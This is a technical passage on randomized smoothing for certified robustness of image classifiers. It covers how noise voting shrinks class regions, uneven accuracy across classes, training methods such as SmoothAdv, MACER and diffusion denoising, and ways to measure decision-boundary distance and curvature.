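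An image at the centre of the smaller ball has a margin of 13 under the base classifier, more than seven times the Euclidean length of the largest change the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. The smoothed classifier still misclassifies it because the noise is longer than the margin.

### Curvature and the blur-and-threshold scheme

For small σ, the movement of a smooth boundary depends on its principal curvatures, the amounts by which it bends along its main directions. Place a boundary point at the origin and let the z axis point into the region. Nearby, the boundary has the form

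z = ½ (κ₁y₁² + κ₂y₂² + … )

where the y's run along the surface and each κ is a principal curvature, positive where the region bulges outward. Now move a distance t into the region. A noisy copy stays inside if t plus the noise along z exceeds the height of the boundary beneath the copy. The noise along z is as likely to be positive as negative, and each y² averages σ². The vote is therefore tied, to a first approximation, when

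t = (σ²/2)(κ₁ + κ₂ + … )

The boundary retreats by this distance. It advances where the sum is negative, and it does not move where the surface bends equally in opposite ways along different directions.

Every principal curvature of a ball's surface is 1/R, so the predicted shift is (d − 1)σ²/(2R). For the ball of radius 20, this gives 4.8, compared with the true shift of 5.6. For the ball of radius 13, it gives 7.4, but smoothing actually removes the ball entirely. The formula is accurate only while the shift is small compared with the radius.

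The sum has one term for each direction along the surface, which gives 3,071 terms for CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25, the shift is therefore about 96 times the mean curvature. A boundary that curves only as much as a sphere of radius 100 moves by almost 1, which is more than many of the radii that smoothing certifies.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, relate a classifier's curvature to the effect of smoothing using an approximation from reliability engineering. The approximation uses the distance and curvature of a system's failure surface to estimate the chance that a random disturbance makes the system fail. They conclude, in agreement with the derivation above, that smoothing moves the boundary closer to an image in a convex part of its region and farther from an image in a concave part.

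They illustrate the favourable case with an ImageNet photograph and ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. An attack on the base network found a nearby boundary point. They had to continue about 4.0 farther in the same direction to reach the smoothed classifier's boundary. One would expect this if the wrong class's region extended toward the photograph in a bulge or spike that the noise mostly missed. However, they measured along only one line, and the boundary may be closer in another direction.

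Smoothing a two-class classifier is exactly one step of a method that Merriman, Bence and Osher proposed in 1992 for computing mean curvature flow. The method repeatedly blurs and thresholds a region to approximate a flow in which each point of a surface moves at a speed set by the curvature there. Bumps flatten under this flow, and small closed surfaces shrink until they vanish. *The thresholding scheme for mean curvature flow and de Giorgi's ideas* (Laux and Otto, 2019) defines one step as a blur with a Gaussian of variance h followed by a cut at one half. In its convention, the surface moves at half the sum of its principal curvatures, which gives the shift derived above when h = σ². The paper does not discuss classifiers, but the equivalence follows from the definitions of smoothing and of the thresholding step.

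In *Convergence of Diffusion Generated Motion to Motion by Mean Curvature*, Swartz and Yip (2017) prove that the scheme converges to the flow as the steps shrink, provided the starting surface is smooth and closed. They first show that a single step moves the surface by an amount of order σ², with an error of order σ³ relative to the exact flow. They then show that the curvature stays bounded from step to step, so the errors do not build up. The proof covers a limited time during which the surface remains smooth.

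*Strong convergence of the thresholding scheme for the mean curvature flow* (2022) covers singularities, such as the moment when a region disappears, if the region starts as an intersection of finitely many bounded sets whose curvature sum is positive everywhere on the boundary. *Convergence of the thresholding scheme for multi-phase mean-curvature flow* (2016) covers several regions at once, which corresponds to a classifier with many classes.

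These theorems concern many small steps, whereas randomized smoothing takes a single large one. The difference hardly matters for a ball. Mean curvature flow over the corresponding time reduces R² by (d − 1)σ², and one blur reduces it by about dσ², so both shrink the radius from 20 to 14.4. For a slab, the flow never moves the sides because they are flat, but one blur removes the slab if it is narrower than 1.35σ. The results differ because curvature describes the boundary near one point, while a large blur is also affected by other parts of the boundary within reach of the noise.

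Those other pieces can also keep a region from vanishing. A single stripe of width σ would vanish on its own. If two classes alternate in endless stripes of that width, every boundary stays exactly in place by symmetry, but no class ever gets more than 50.5% of the votes. The certified radii are therefore close to zero, and a program working from a finite number of samples would almost always abstain.

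### Theorems on bounded and semi-bounded regions

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove that class regions shrink under conditions that do not require a smooth boundary or small noise. They follow one class among c and count a point in its smoothed region whenever the class gets at least 1/c of the votes. No class can win with less, so this can only overestimate the region, and the actual region shrinks at least as much as they prove.

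Their result for bounded regions applies to any region that fits inside some ball, even if the region is in several pieces. Let R be the radius of the smallest such ball. After smoothing, the region fits inside a smaller ball if

σ > R√c / √(2(d − 1))

Enlarging a region never lowers its vote share at any point, so the smoothed region lies inside the smoothed version of the enclosing ball. The proof therefore only needs to show that smoothing shrinks the ball. The paper also proves that the region vanishes if σ > R√c/√d.

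These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. For a ball of radius 1 and two classes, Mohapatra and colleagues computed the noise level at which the region vanishes. The region vanishes at 0.651 in 3 dimensions and 0.141 in 50, while their formula guarantees this only above 0.82 and 0.20. The gap is wider with ten classes. The formula guarantees that a ball of radius 20 among CIFAR-10 images vanishes by σ = 1.14, but the direct calculation puts the limit at about 0.36.

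A semi-bounded region extends without limit but fits inside a half-space. Here the theorem requires a cone that contains the region and is narrow enough:

tan θ < √( (d − 1) / (2c log(c − 1)) )

For such a region, the farthest point in the direction of the cone's tip moves back once σ is large enough. The σ required depends on how far the region's own tip lies behind the cone's. The condition on the angle is mild, allowing θ up to 83.2° for CIFAR-10 and 75.2° for ImageNet (a half-space has θ = 90°). With two classes, log(c − 1) is zero, so every angle below 90° qualifies.

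If the region is a cone, smoothing moves its tip inward by a distance proportional to σ. Mohapatra and colleagues also give a lower bound on this distance, which is 8.6σ for a 45° cone on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25 the bound is about 2.2, again well below the 13.9 from the direct two-class estimate.

It is less clear whether the regions of real networks meet these conditions. Mohapatra and colleagues note that images with pixel values from 0 to 1 all lie in a ball of radius √d/2. If a class region lay inside that ball, smoothing with σ of 0.708 or more would leave nothing to certify in any dimension. The more exact ball calculation lowers this limit to about 0.5. For a CIFAR-10 class whose region contained only valid pixel values, the limit would be about 0.14, because noise usually pushes at least one of the 3,072 values outside the range.

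Yet the same paper reports networks trained with noise that still recognise about a fifth of the images in their worst class at σ = 1. Those class regions must reach far beyond the valid images, because a network assigns a class to every list of numbers, including ones that no photograph could produce, and many of the noisy inputs counted in the vote are of that kind. The regions might still lie within a much larger ball or a cone, but the accuracy figures are not enough to tell.

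### Unequal accuracy across classes

If some regions shrink and others grow, accuracy should fall more for some classes than for others. Mohapatra and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks trained at the same noise level that they later used for voting. The table gives the accuracy of the worst and best class, along with two averages of the certified radius:

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Mean radius, wrong answers counted as 0 | Mean radius, correct answers only |
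|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

In the class-by-class example, accuracy on cats falls from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.00, while accuracy on ships is still 68% at σ = 1.00. The average radius among correctly classified images rises as σ increases, so this number alone would suggest steady improvement. When misclassified images count as zero, the average peaks near σ = 0.5 and then declines.

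They also smoothed networks trained only on clean images, which separates the effect of voting from that of noise-augmented training. The imbalance between classes was much worse in these networks. Without smoothing, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy ranged from 78% to 96% across the ten classes. At σ = 0.5, at least eight classes had 0% accuracy and one had 98%. On ImageNet, the median class accuracy fell from 78% without smoothing to 10% at σ = 0.25 and 0% at σ = 0.5, where the best class still reached 56%.

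Voting alone can thus produce extreme imbalance, but these results do not show that the losing classes had ball-like or cone-like regions. A network trained without noise may assign nearly all noisy images to one class, which then wins the vote almost everywhere. That class's region fills most of the space where noisy images lie, whatever the shape of the other regions. The figures for networks trained with noise might also have another cause, because noise hides the small details that separate a cat from a dog and so might lower any classifier's accuracy on cats. A direct test would compare the curvature of the boundary around cats and ships before smoothing, but Mohapatra and colleagues measured accuracy instead.

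Noise-augmented training reduces the imbalance without removing it. At σ = 0.12, class accuracies ranged from 0% to 100% for the network trained on clean images and from 67% to 94% for one trained with noise. Mohapatra and colleagues then tried more noisy copies of each training image. Using ten copies instead of one raised the accuracy of the worst class from 67% to 76% at σ = 0.12, and from 22% to 28% at σ = 1.00. With fifty copies, it fell to 3% at σ = 1.00. The researchers suggest that training with noise enlarges compact classes, which partly offsets the shrinkage but can also make those classes dominate if it goes too far.

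In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) give a different reason for the overall loss of accuracy. They prove that above a critical noise level, a class of networks trained with noise cannot fit some labelings of the training images that it could fit without noise, so it cannot learn some boundaries that would separate those images perfectly. The shrinking of convex regions may explain why the loss is uneven.

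### Attempts to reduce the imbalance

One remedy is to use less noise near the boundary. Súkeník and colleagues illustrate this with points on a disc divided into two sectors, one of them very narrow. Smoothing with σ = 0.6 everywhere shrinks the narrow sector, as the wedge calculation predicts. When σ varies by location but still averages 0.6, the smoothed classifier correctly classifies some of the points that were misclassified with constant σ.

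Varying the noise level σ between inputs complicates the guarantee. If σ is smaller at a neighbouring point than at x, the worst-case rival region is a ball instead of a half-space. In many dimensions, noise vectors at a given σ all have nearly the same length, so the noisy copies at two different noise levels lie in two thin shells. For CIFAR-10, the shells have radii of about 27.7 for σ = 0.5 and 26.4 for a σ about 5% smaller, and each is about a third of a unit thick. A rival class could therefore cover almost all of the inner shell and almost none of the outer one, which would give it very few votes at x but a win at the neighbour.

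Súkeník and colleagues use this to derive a limit on how fast the noise level σ can change. When the leading class has 99.9% of the votes at x, a CIFAR-10 input whose σ is less than 0.953 times the σ at x can never be certified from x, however close it is. For ImageNet, the threshold is 0.994. The noise level can therefore change only very gradually, which leaves little room to protect a narrow region while smoothing its surroundings heavily. Their design stays within this limit and eases some of the problems on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but they say it needs further improvement.

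Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, keep the noise constant and change the training. They use the smoothed classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it assigns images of class j to class i. They set its diagonal to zero, so column j adds up to class j's error rate. They prove that the worst class's error for new images is at most a constant times the matrix's largest eigenvalue on the training images, plus a term that depends on the network's weights and the number of training examples. Their method penalizes this eigenvalue during training.

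The eigenvalue is only a proxy for the worst error. For two classes with error rates of 10% and 40%, the eigenvalue is √(0.1 × 0.4), or 20%. Jin and colleagues report that the factor linking the eigenvalue to the worst error is close to one, and that the penalty improved certified robustness for the worst class on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The vote still shrinks convex regions by the same amount, so training can help a weak class only by giving it a larger or differently shaped region before the vote.

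## How does training for smoothing move the boundary of the underlying network?

Standard training uses only clean images, so it does little to control how the base classifier's regions divide the noisy copies of an image. At σ = 0.25, these copies lie about 14 away from the original CIFAR-10 image in L2 distance. Lin and colleagues report that the predictions of a network trained only on clean images can fluctuate substantially under noise, and that its certified accuracy drops sharply. The network's boundary can separate the clean images well while the majority vote over noisy copies still misclassifies most of those images.

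### Noise-augmented training

The simplest remedy is noise-augmented training, which adds random noise to the training images. This blurs the distribution of images, and the best boundary for the blurred distribution is usually different from the best boundary for the original.

Suppose the training set has only two images, a and b, from different classes and 10 apart. The probability density of a noisy copy of a at a point z is proportional to exp(−‖z − a‖²/(2σ²)), and the same holds for b. The best guess at z is therefore the class of the nearer image, so the best boundary is the flat surface halfway between them, 5 from each. Standard training only requires the boundary to separate the two images, so it could pass at a distance of 1 from a. Voting does not move the halfway surface, because it is flat, and the certified radius at a can then approach 5.

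With many training images, each one has a weight at z that falls off with distance in the same way, and the best answer is the class with the largest total weight. When σ is small, that class depends almost entirely on the nearest image. As σ grows, more distant images also affect the answer, and parts of the boundary that depend on a few isolated images disappear.

### When training noise helps and when it hurts

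Blurring the training data can also remove regions that the vote depends on. In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) study this for two classes and let the training noise differ from the noise used in voting. They assume that training finds the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate on the training distribution. In their model, training with noise blurs the original regions and cuts the result at one half, and the vote then does the same to the new regions. They compare error rates on unattacked inputs only, so the theory does not cover certified radii.

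The outcome depends on the interference distance, which is the distance between separate regions of the same class. If the regions are balls that lie far apart, each one shrinks twice, first from training noise and then from voting. At σ = 0.25, voting alone shrinks a CIFAR-10 ball of radius 20 to 14.4, but training noise of the same strength followed by voting shrinks it to 4. Pal and Sulam prove that, for certain ball-shaped regions, training with noise drawn uniformly from a ball always raises the error rate if the regions are too far apart for the noise to reach from one to another.

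Regions that lie close together can support each other. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line, and class 1 occupies the stretches from 0 to 1 and from 1.4 to 2.4, with class 0 everywhere else. For simplicity, let the noise be uniform instead of Gaussian:

1. Vote without training noise, using copies from an interval of total width 4.4. Class 1 has a total length of 2, so it gets at most 2/4.4, or 45%, of the votes anywhere and disappears.
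2. Now train with noise of width 1. In the middle of the gap, class 0 supplies 0.4 of the interval and class 1 supplies 0.6. The trained network therefore assigns the gap to class 1, whose region now runs without a break from 0 to 2.4.
3. Vote again with width 4.4. In the middle, class 1 gets 2.4/4.4, or 55%, and it wins everywhere between 0 and 2.4.

The vote now misclassifies only the gap, which has length 0.4, rather than a length of 2 as before. But if the gap is 0.6 wide, the training noise is too narrow to fill it, and class 1 disappears in the vote as before. Pal and Sulam use an example of this type and extend it to any number of dimensions. The example also shows why the two noise levels need not match. The training noise has to be wide enough to fill the gaps between regions, while the voting noise depends on the radius one wants to certify.

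They checked this on artificial data, placing discs of radius 10 at random in a square of side 100. Training noise never helped when the minimum gap between discs was 3, but it did help with smaller minimum gaps once the voting noise was strong enough.

They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at many noise levels between 0 and 1, then smoothed each network at various levels in the same range. They used 100 noisy copies per image on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. Training with some noise always reduced the smoothed classifier's error, but the best noise level for training did not always match the level used for smoothing. From this they suggest that real image classes have small interference distances. They did not measure that distance, and say it remains unclear how to determine it efficiently for real data.

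A simpler explanation for why training with noise helps is that the network trains on the kind of noisy input it must classify during smoothing. The theory leaves this out because it assumes a classifier that already gives the best answer everywhere.

Its formula for the blurred classifier also requires clean inputs to be spread evenly over the range of the noise, but photographs fill very little of pixel space. Pal and Sulam average the class probabilities around a noisy input using the noise density alone. When clean inputs are spread unevenly, the average must also give more weight to places where they are common, since the noisy input more likely came from there. With isolated images, this correct weighting can enlarge regions instead of shrinking them. In the example with two images, it moves the boundary from distance 1 to distance 5.

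### SmoothAdv: attacking the vote during training

Noise-augmented training trains the network to classify noisy copies of each training image correctly. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduces SmoothAdv, which trains the network so that the majority vote over noisy copies is also correct at the worst point within a distance ε of the image. The clouds of noisy copies around the points within this distance overlap heavily, but the worst point is the one where the network misclassifies the largest share of the cloud.

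To find that point, the attack needs a gradient, and a count of votes has none that is useful. Salman and colleagues therefore average the network's probability for the correct class, F, over the noise. The attack maximises the negative logarithm of this average, and it estimates the gradient at a point x′ from m noise vectors δ₁, …, δ_m:

gradient ≈ −∇ log [ (1/m) Σ F(x′ + δ_i) ]

One training update then goes as follows:

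1. Draw m noise vectors for the training image, with m between 1 and 8.
2. Estimate the gradient from the m noisy copies and use it for one step of projected gradient descent within a distance ε of the original.
3. Repeat the second step, using the same noise vectors each time. On CIFAR-10 the number of steps was between 2 and 10.
4. Add the same noise vectors to the attacked image, and update the weights on these copies with the original label.

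Taking the logarithm after averaging F over the noisy copies concentrates the attack on copies near the base network's boundary, where votes can still change. With two classes, where F is a logistic function of the score difference, the gradient of F is F(1 − F) times the gradient of that difference. A copy with F = 0.5 therefore has a weight of 0.25 in the estimate, while a copy with F = 0.99 or F = 0.01 has a weight of about 0.01. Averaging the logarithms instead changes the weight to 1 − F, which puts most of the weight on copies that the network already gets wrong. Salman and colleagues note that Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack of this kind and found it ineffective.

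The estimate is biased for any finite m, but it worked better than an unbiased alternative that needs no gradient of the network. Salman and colleagues suspect that the alternative varies too much from sample to sample. They certified the trained networks in the ordinary way, by counting votes:

| Images | Radius | Noise-augmented training | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
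| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 7% | 18% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| ImageNet | 3.5 | 9% | 17% |

Each figure is the certified accuracy of the best network for that radius, so no single network achieves all the figures in a column. A larger ε during training raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered it at small ones. Pre-training and extra unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81% at a radius of 0.25 but made little difference at radii of 1 and above.

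Salman and colleagues also smoothed networks that they had trained against attacks on the base network itself. The resulting classifiers had noticeably lower certified accuracy at all radii, even when training added noise to the attacked images. Such an attack looks for a nearby point that the base network misclassifies in a single pass. Moving the base boundary away from that point does not necessarily make the network classify more noisy copies correctly at a distance of 14.

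### MACER and consistency training

The certified radius can also be part of the training loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, divide the failures of a smoothed classifier into wrong answers and correct answers whose radius R is below a target. Their loss has one term for each. The first is the ordinary loss for a wrong answer, and the second is

λ × max( target + slack − R, 0 )

where λ sets the strength of the term and the slack is a small safety margin. To make R respond gradually to the weights, they compute it from averaged class probabilities instead of votes. The second term applies only to images that the smoothed classifier already gets right, and it stops once their radius is large enough. The method needs no attack steps, and on ImageNet it took 39% less training time than adversarial training.

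Jeong and Shin published consistency training in 2020. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes its two goals: the smoothed classifier's output should stay stable in a neighbourhood of the image, and it should stay far from an even split between classes. The second goal rules out a network that gives every class the same probability everywhere, which would be perfectly stable.

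Both methods favour base classifiers whose region for the correct class covers nearly all of the noise cloud around an image. Neither controls where in the cloud the remaining errors lie, so a thin region of another class could still come close to the clean image.

### Easy images gain and hard images lose

Many papers compare these methods by the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average mostly reflects progress on images that are already easy, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. Raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.76σ to its radius, slightly more than the roughly 0.71σ gained by raising another image's share from 0% to 76%.

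A classifier that always returns the same class can therefore have a large average radius. On two equally common classes it is right half the time, and with σ = 1 and 100,000 votes its average radius is about 1.9. A classifier that gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image cannot exceed 1.28. With few votes, which classifier has the larger average radius depends on the number of votes. The constant classifier is ahead with 50 votes (0.565 against 0.544), slightly behind with 100 (0.750 against 0.756) and ahead again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

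Sun and colleagues then compared trained CIFAR-10 networks. At σ = 0.5 the certified accuracies were:

| Training method | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-augmented | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
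| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues' test method | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

CAT-RS is a 2023 method that applies different losses to easy and hard images. Compared with plain noise-augmented training, the later methods give more images vote shares near 1, but also give more images shares near 0. The average does not show this, just as it did not show the difference between cats and ships.

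Images that produce larger gradients influence training more. In networks trained with noise alone, the average gradient from easy images, those with more than half the votes, was 0.45 times that from hard ones. The ratio was 0.78 for consistency training, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

Sun and colleagues designed the last method in the table to test this explanation. After a warm-up period, they discarded the hard training images and, among the rest, showed the network those with larger radii more often. They also turned each noise vector towards a direction that fooled the network, without changing the vector's length. The method gave the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tried. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best method's improvement over noise-augmented training.

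The finding is partly true by definition, since an image without a majority has no radius and cannot contribute to the average. The growth in the number of such images is more informative. The gains are still real. CAT-RS certifies 38.5% of images at a radius of 1, compared with 23.7% for noise-augmented training, and Sun and colleagues say that the field has made progress. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of vote shares, or the best certified accuracy at each radius.

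The vote share is also the most direct measurement of the base classifier's geometry in these comparisons. It estimates how much of the noise distribution around an image falls in the correct class's region, but it doesn't measure the base boundary's distance from the image or its curvature. We can reasonably infer from the rise in certified accuracy that these methods push the smoothed boundary away from easy images, but we would need a separate measurement to show that they make the base network's own boundary flatter or more distant.

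### Denoising before classification

The correct class can win the vote without retraining a pretrained classifier if another network first removes the noise. The two networks together form the base classifier, and the guarantee still holds because it applies to any function. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, which they learn to do from training images mixed with known amounts of Gaussian noise.

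The program must tell the diffusion model how much noise to expect. At each of its stages t the model works on images of the form √α_t x + √(1 − α_t) × noise, so the right stage for smoothing is the one where

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

The model's pixel values run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as usual, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes σ = 1. This gives α_t = 1/2, and the program multiplies the noisy image by √(1/2), or about 0.71, before passing it on.

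To generate a new picture, a diffusion model removes noise over hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues call the model once and use its best estimate of the clean image. This is much faster, and the classifier is more accurate on the result. They argue that the first call already uses all the available information about the image, and that each further step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy information.

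The denoiser leaves the classifier's own boundary where it was but changes which noisy inputs end up on each side of it. Suppose again that two images, a and b, are 10 apart, and that the classifier's boundary crosses the line between them at a distance of only 1 from a. If a and b are the only possible images, a perfect denoiser returns a weighted average of the two, with weights equal to their probabilities given the noisy input. The denoiser and classifier together change their answer where a has a weight of 0.9, which at σ = 0.5 is 4.95 from a, almost exactly halfway to b. This combined boundary is flat, so the vote doesn't move it. A good denoiser can make up for a badly placed boundary, at least when the possible images lie far apart compared with the noise.

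On ImageNet, this method certified 71.1% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier result. It roughly matched earlier methods at a radius of 2 but did worse at 3, certifying 13.1% compared with their 23.4%. On CIFAR-10, it certified 76.7% at a radius of 0.25 without retraining, and 79.3% after the classifier was fine-tuned on denoised images.

Much of the gain seems to come from the stronger classifier that denoising allows. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had 87 million parameters and was pretrained on a large collection of other images. Hedayatnia and colleagues used the 110-layer network common in earlier work. With that network, diffusion denoising without fine-tuning certified 61.4%, 45.2%, 30.6% and 23.0% at radii of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, close to the 61%, 43%, 32% and 22% from plain noise-augmented training.

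Real denoisers also make errors. If the diffusion model misjudges the noise, the denoised image differs from the clean one by σ times the error in the model's estimate, so the same error moves the image farther at a higher noise level. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the distance between clean and denoised versions of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images grew steadily with σ, both in Euclidean length and on a scale of perceived similarity. They infer that some denoised images cross the classifier's boundary, but they did not measure the distance to the boundary. *DiffSmooth* (2023) proves that, with high probability, the recovered image stays within a bounded distance of the original. This guarantees the same prediction only if the classifier's margin is larger than that bound.

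Hedayatnia and colleagues address this by adversarially training the classifier on the denoiser's mistakes. They start from a random noise vector, adjust it until the classifier mislabels the denoised image, and fine-tune the classifier on that image. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 to 46.6%, from 42.8% with fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images. SmoothAdv with extra data was still better at a radius of 0.25, with 74.9% against 69.6%. On ImageNet, the new method certified 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 29% at 3, compared with 68% and 22%, but these figures come from 100 test images, so the differences are only six and seven images.

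### Noise inside the network, and noise chosen for each image

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, add noise inside the network during both training and prediction, and they restrict each layer so that the averaged class scores can change at most twice as fast as the input. If the input moves by r, each score changes by at most 2r, so the gap between the two leading scores shrinks by at most 4r. A quarter of that gap is therefore a certified radius. The restriction limits how abruptly the network's scores can change, whereas the training losses above only encourage them to change gradually. Dhar and colleagues report certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 56.7% at a radius of 0.5 and 36.5% at a radius of 1 with σ = 0.25.

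The other methods still use one noise level for every image, although the best level differs widely between images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this variation on CIFAR-10 and trained a second network to set the level for each image. The second network is also smoothed, using a fixed amount of noise, to certify a radius within which the level it sets stays constant. The ordinary theorem therefore applies to the classifier inside that radius, and the final guarantee is the smaller of the two radii. This avoids the tight limit that Súkeník and colleagues found for noise levels that vary within the certified area.

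Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than with earlier methods that vary the noise, by a relative 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20% at 0.75. Prediction took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. The design also adds surfaces in the input space at which the chosen noise level changes. No certificate can extend across these surfaces, even where the class is the same on both sides.

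## How can a boundary in thousands of dimensions be measured?

A program can compute a network's scores and their gradients at any single input, but it cannot list all the inputs where two scores are equal. Researchers therefore learn about a real network's boundary only by testing single points. They can use an attack to search for the nearest input that the network misclassifies, second derivatives to measure how the surface bends at one point, or random noise to sample the inputs around an image. Each method gives misleading results for some shapes of boundary.

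### Upper and lower bounds on the distance

An attack that succeeds with a change of length 0.5 proves that the margin is at most 0.5. The true margin may be much smaller, because the attack can miss a shorter change. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compare two attacks on an ImageNet photograph of a panda. The attack aimed at the class "miniature poodle" needed a Euclidean change of 0.189, but the one that could end in any wrong class needed only 0.024.

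*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) shows the same problem on artificial data that lie on a sphere. For these data, a theorem gives the largest possible average distance to the nearest error at a given error rate. Some trained networks seem to exceed this limit slightly, which is impossible. The paper attributes this to noise in the estimates and notes that the attack may not find the closest error.

Certificates give a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, but a smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid bound for the base network, but it is usually too loose to be useful. Ford and colleagues point out that finding the exact distance requires solving an NP-hard problem for each test image, so no known method stays fast as networks grow.

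The published distance to a large network's boundary is therefore usually the length of the shortest successful perturbation that an attack found. If one network has a larger published distance than another, its boundary may be farther away, or the attack may have worked less well on it.

### Finding points on the boundary

Bisection finds a boundary point between any two inputs that the classifier assigns to different classes. Each round classifies the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends still have different classes. Twenty rounds narrow the interval to about a millionth of its original length.

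The crossing the search finds may not be the first. Suppose the class changes at a distance of 1 from the image, changes back at 1.5 and changes again at 3.2. A search between 0 and 4 first tests the point at 2, which has the image's own class, so it discards the two nearer crossings and ends at 3.2. Such lines occur in real networks. *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019) shows a straight line between two ImageNet photographs with the same predicted class that passes through four other regions.

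The thesis also tests whether a class region is in one piece. If the straight line between two images leaves the region, the program moves the line's midpoint back into the region by the smallest change it can find, and treats the two halves in the same way. Three experiments with 1,000 pairs each suggested that a connecting path always exists. The paths were on average only 0.01% longer than a straight line. This was true even when one image was an adversarial example that looked like something else. The program checks each path at closely spaced points, so it could miss a very thin gap. The regions are not convex, since a random mixture of two images from the same region stays inside it only about 80% of the time.

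To map a larger part of the surface, Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for 50 directions. Next, they used bisection to find the boundary along 100 random combinations of these directions. They excluded the many crossings that lay outside the valid range of pixel values, which could leave as few as about 40% of the sampled directions for a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images. Distant crossings are more likely to be out of range, so the average distance over the remaining directions is probably too small.

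Some earlier studies instead replaced any out-of-range pixel value with the nearest allowed value, which changes the direction of the step. For example, take an image with two pixels, (0.5, 0), and the perpendicular changes (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3). The second change would make a pixel negative, and replacing that value with zero leaves a change of (0.3, 0), which is at 45° to the first change instead of 90°. Paiton and colleagues repeated two such procedures on 100 MNIST images, and no pair of directions stayed perpendicular. Replacing pixel values in this way makes counts of the independent directions that lead to an error unreliable.

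### The shape operator

Measuring curvature requires second derivatives. Let F = f_i − f_j, where i is the image's own class, so that F is positive inside its region and zero on the boundary. Let H be the Hessian of F, the table of all its second derivatives. At a boundary point, the unit normal is n = ∇F/‖∇F‖, and the matrix P = I − nnᵀ removes the part of any vector that points along n. The shape operator is then

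S = −PHP / ‖∇F‖

Its eigenvectors along the surface are the main bending directions, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures.

The formula follows from a short calculation. Move a distance s from the boundary point along a unit vector v in the tangent plane, then a distance t along n to return to the surface. To second order, F changes by t‖∇F‖ + (s²/2)vᵀHv. This change must be zero, so

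t = −(s²/2) vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

A surface with curvature κ in direction v rises by κs²/2 over a distance s along v, so κ = −vᵀHv/‖∇F‖. Dividing by the gradient's length is necessary because doubling all the network's scores doubles H without moving the boundary. The gradient doubles too, so κ stays the same.

A sphere of radius r gives a simple check. With F = r² − ‖x‖², the gradient on its surface has length 2r and the Hessian is −2 times the identity matrix. The shape operator is therefore P/r, which gives the correct curvature of 1/r in every direction along the surface and 0 along the normal.

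Paiton and colleagues used this test to compare published formulas and concluded that two earlier ones were wrong. The formula printed in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis uses the full gradient in P instead of the unit normal. On a sphere of radius 10, the gradient has length 20, so P multiplies the normal direction by 1 − 400 = −399 instead of removing it. The normalisation may be missing only from the printed formula, in which case the thesis's measurements are unaffected.

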